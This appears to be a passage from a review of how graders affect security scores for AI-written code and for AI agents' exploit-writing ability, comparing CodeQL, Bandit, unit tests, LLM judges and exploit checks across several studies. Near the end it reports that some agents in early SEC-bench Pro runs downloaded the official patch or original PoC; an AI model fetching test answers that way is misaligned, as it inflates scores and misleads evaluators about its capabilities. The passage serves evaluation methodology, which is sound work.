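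On the new tasks, CodeQL passed nearly every program, with or without a technique, which left almost no room for improvement. The other graders did register changes, but not always in the same direction. These are the results for GPT-3.5, the model that PromSec's authors had used, on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench:

| Share of programs | GPT-3.5 alone | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|
| No alert from CodeQL | 99.0% | 99.1% |
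| No alert from Bearer | 64.5% | 73.3% |
| No alert from Bandit | 75.4% | 84.7% |
| Passes every unit test | 50.8% | 31.7% |
| Passes every unit test, with no alert from any analyzer | 32.2% | 24.5% |

Depending on the row, PromSec made no difference to security, improved it by about nine percentage points, or reduced the number of usable programs.

Most of the other techniques also lowered the joint score. The final version of the study, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2026), adds that many of them cut the original model's performance by more than half. CodeGuard+ was a partial exception, raising the joint score for CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench but lowering it for DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. It also had an advantage because the researchers chose its restrictions after seeing which weaknesses the analyzers had found in each model's ordinary code.

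Dai and colleagues then manually checked a sample of programs written by Mistral with SVEN. The published counts cover 42 programs, 21 of them insecure. The last column is calculated from those counts.

| Grader | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged | Share it would report as secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 95% |
| Bandit | 3 of 21 | 2 of 21 | 88% |
| Bearer | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | 64% |
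| Qwen2.5-72B (language model) | 20 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (language model) | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 0% |

The true share was 50%. Depending on the grader, a paper could therefore report the same programs as almost entirely secure or entirely insecure without making an arithmetic error.

The hand check also limits what the study can establish. The study's joint score relies on the three analyzers and uses no attacks, and one false alarm from any analyzer fails a program. The drop in working code is better supported, since the unit tests measure it directly. On the other collection, even GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of tasks, so the joint scores there could not fall much.

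#### Tests that check both properties

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec in January 2026. They used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of vulnerability, whose tests check both function and security. They also graded the programs with CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o:

| Share graded secure | CodeQL | Bandit | GPT-4o | Tests (works and is secure) |
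|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 61.2% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 54.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 80.7% | 20.6% | 13.3% |

The graders rank the techniques in nearly the same order here. CodeQL, Bandit and the tests all put PromSec first, SVEN second and SafeCoder third, and GPT-4o swaps only the last two. But CodeQL's figures are 7 to 22 times those from the tests, so it would have been adequate for choosing a technique but badly misleading for deciding whether to trust the code.

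Tessa and colleagues describe the difference as an overestimate of security. Much of it arises because the graders measure different things, since 37% to 60% of the programs did not work and an analyzer doesn't check for that. Weak models explain part of the failure rate. SVEN runs on the CodeGen models, which, with SVEN's secure prefix, solved at most 17% of the tasks in an ordinary programming benchmark on the first attempt. The CodeSecEval comparison also leaves out the models without the techniques, so it shows that the final code was poor, but not that the techniques made it worse. The study by Dai and colleagues is better evidence on that question.

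The study's other purpose was to see whether the techniques survive a change in the prompt. One change rephrased comments as a novice's questions. Another reversed the security advice in the comments, for instance by telling the model to disable input validation. PromSec's results depended completely on the grader:

| PromSec | Original prompts | Reversed advice | Novice's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
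| No alert from CodeQL | 98.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Passes the tests | 13.3% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Does not work | 60.0% | 70.8% | 76.0% |

According to CodeQL, PromSec became slightly more secure under pressure, but the tests show that it lost most of its few good programs. The novice's questions are a fairer trial than the reversed advice, because a model that follows reversed advice is arguably doing what the prompt asked.

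The paper's summary reports that 3% to 17% of programs remained secure and functional under these changes. Those figures come from a combined score that supposedly counts only programs that pass every grader, but it is often higher than the score from the tests alone. That would be impossible if programs had to pass every grader, so the figures for the separate graders are more reliable.

### Whether newer models write safer code

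In *Smarter, but Not Safer* (2026), Cannavale and colleagues tracked four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues. They mainly measured the gap between the share of programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only one of the three families whose models anyone can download.

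In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues repeated the exercise with three successive versions from each of seven model families, five of them downloadable, and reached a more favourable conclusion. When each program counts as a single attempt, six of the seven families had a significantly narrower gap in their newest main model than in their oldest, including all five downloadable ones. The exception was Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 28 percentage points, close to the 29.6 points the earlier study found for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest gap among the newest main models, at 13 points.

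Google's result depends on the choice of score as much as on the code. Between its oldest and newest main models, the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94%. The other published figures imply these changes:

| Google's main models | Oldest | Newest |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | About 38% | About 66% |
| Gap between working and secure code | About 31 points | About 28 points |
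| Insecure share of working programs | About 44% | About 30% |

All three rows use the same test verdicts. The gap barely moved because it grows when more programs work, even if a smaller share of the working ones are insecure. By the other two measures, Google's models became considerably safer.

The results also depend on the number of attempts. With 50 attempts per task, the gap is the share of tasks for which a model produces working code but never a secure version. Google improved significantly on this measure, while Qwen and Moonshot, which had improved on single attempts, did not. A single attempt is closer to what happens when a developer accepts the first answer.

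#### How much rests on CWEval's tests

All of these figures depend on CWEval, which tries only a few attacks per weakness and has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses. Newer models' training data may also include the tasks.

These limits affect the finding that newer models are safer, because it depends on attacks that failed. They have less effect on the finding that no model family has closed the gap, which depends on attacks that succeeded. Santos de Moura and colleagues similarly argue that training on the tasks could exaggerate the improvement but can't explain why nearly every model still fails on log injection.

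An apparent decline in security can also depend on the oracle. The newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors on resource exhaustion (CWE-400). The older models' code searched for a user's text literally, while the newest models' code treats it as a search pattern, which lets an attacker make the search extremely slow. CWEval counts that as insecure, but the decline would disappear if it excluded CWE-400, as von Arx and colleagues did in their main results.

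The prompt can also influence the verdict. Across all 32 models, 80% of the working Python programs for tasks on loading untrusted data (CWE-502) were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The Python prompt imports an unsafe loader, which most programs used, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default. Part of the difference therefore comes from the loaders the models were given.

In an earlier study, Elgedawy and colleagues used CodeQL and manual review to check code from nine AI platforms from November 2023 to March 2025. By the end, every platform could produce working code for all nine tasks after requests for revision, but the number of vulnerabilities had not fallen consistently. This seems to contradict the CWEval result, but the grader may not be the reason, because the tasks, models and dates also differed. Finding out would require running both graders on the same programs.

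### Grading a dangerous capability

Graders also determine how dangerous a model appears. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could write a working PoC for 344 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the browser JavaScript engines V8 and SpiderMonkey. Each agent had 90 minutes, the names of the relevant source files and the type of flaw, but not the original PoC.

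The grader here grades attacks instead of programs, so it can wrongly credit an attack on the wrong flaw or reject a valid attack. Lee and colleagues compared two automatic rules with their own reviewed verdicts. The lenient rule credits any crash. The strict rule, which several other benchmarks use, requires a crash on the vulnerable version and a clean run on the patched one.

| Tasks credited | Any crash | Crash, then clean after the patch | Reviewed verdict |
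|---|---|---|---|
| Linux: GPT-5.5 | 116 | 52 | 106 |
| Linux: GPT-5.4 | 84 | 44 | 72 |
| Linux: Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 37 | 54 |
| V8: GPT-5.5 | 58 | 18 | 49 |
| V8: GPT-5.4 | 42 | 16 | 36 |
| V8: Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 17 | 23 |

On Linux, the lenient rule credited GPT-5.5 with ten crashes unrelated to the intended flaw. The strict rule erred much more often, rejecting 56 of the 106 real successes and crediting two false ones. It rejected some real successes because the patched version stopped safely but reported an error code, or because the test environment failed. It rejected others because the patched version still crashed from a related bug that the patch had not fixed. Across all models and targets, the strict rule rejected 204 of 464 real successes.

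The three models rank in the same order on Linux under every grader, but not on V8. There, GPT-5.4 solved 13 more tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, but they tied under the lenient rule and Opus led by one under the strict rule. Six of the 17 successes that Opus got under the strict rule were false, compared with one of GPT-5.4's 16.

The strict rule also understated progress. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of Linux vulnerabilities solved rose by 34 under the reviewed verdicts but by only 8 under the strict rule. A strict rule is less cautious than it sounds when the capability is dangerous, because it can make a fast-improving model look almost static.

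Lee and colleagues propose using a language model as the judge. It reads the records of each attack on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions, and decides whether the crash came from the intended flaw. The judge accepted 97.2% of the real successes, and 99.1% of the attacks it accepted were real successes. The same team built the judge and produced the reviewed verdicts used to check it, but the review covered every attack the judge had accepted and every rejected one that crashed the vulnerable version.

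### The graders behind widely quoted figures

People often quote figures about insecure AI-written code without naming the grader that produced them. Both papers by Tessa and colleagues, for example, begin with the statistic that models write vulnerable code in 33% to 45% of tasks, and neither names the grader.

Other commonly cited figures come from very different grading methods. The early finding that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs were vulnerable relied mainly on CodeQL. Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a program can reach an error, and found at least 62% of 331,000 C programs vulnerable. In BaxBench, exploits succeeded against about half of the working applications. These studies also used different languages, tasks and models, so the figures can't be averaged or read as a trend.

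Santos de Moura and colleagues say that AI companies present new models mainly through functional scores, and urge them to publish joint scores as well. Meta develops models and publishes a security benchmark, CyberSecEval, but the benchmark's figures for insecure code come from Meta's own static detector. Lee and colleagues report that OpenAI has used SEC-bench Pro to evaluate GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6. That benchmark measures how well a model attacks software, not whether the code it writes is secure.

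### What a report has to state

A security score is hard to interpret without six pieces of information.

The report should first identify the oracle. If the code was tested with CodeQL, the report should include the version and the rules, since the result depends on both. For an exploit test, it should specify which effect counts as success. For a language model acting as judge, it should name the model and describe the evidence the judge receives.

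A report should also state what rights the attacker had. In an early round of SEC-bench Pro, every attack on Linux ran with full administrator rights, even when an ordinary user could exploit the flaw. When the researchers later replayed the successful attacks on those flaws from an ordinary account, 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 failed, as did 43 of GPT-5.4's 46. The final results therefore come from new runs that gave each attack only the rights a realistic attacker would have.

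A score should be reported with the types of weakness it covers, preferably with separate results for each, because an average can hide a decline. For example, OpenAI's gap narrowed more than any other model family's on single attempts, but its newest models were worse than its oldest at avoiding out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125).

The report should explain the functional gate (the tests a program must pass before its security counts) and how attempts that produce nothing are scored. Tessa and colleagues counted empty answers as failures, which affected about a fifth of SVEN's results. In SEC-bench Pro, a similar decision determines whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5 scores higher. Opus ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks, so it solved only 22% of all 103. Among the tasks each model finished, Opus solved 61% and GPT-5.5 solved 48%. The tasks Opus finished may have been easier, which is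 a reason to prefer the figure for all tasks, but readers need both figures to see the difference.

A grader's error rates should be measured on code like the code under test, and a combined grader needs its own measurement. Tessa and colleagues recommend combining several graders and treating a failure on any one of them as a violation. This catches more insecure programs, but a false alarm from any one grader is also enough to fail a program. If Dai and colleagues had applied this rule to their 42 programs with Llama 3.3 among the graders, no program would have passed.

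Evaluators should report whether agents could get the tests, including from the internet. Some agents in the early SEC-bench Pro runs had network access, and records show them downloading the official patch or the original PoC. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks in those runs and 106 in the final offline runs. The rules on attackers' rights changed at the same time, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of network access alone.

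In CASE-Bench, six models given only the file they were editing wrote code that worked and resisted one recorded attack in 12.6% of attempts (95% confidence interval 9.3% to 16.2%). The 145 tasks covered 28 types of weakness, and each attack had the access described in the original vulnerability report. In an audit, experts agreed with 95.7% of the grader's verdicts. The models never saw the tests, but the vulnerabilities were public, and only 19 of the tasks came from 2024 or later.
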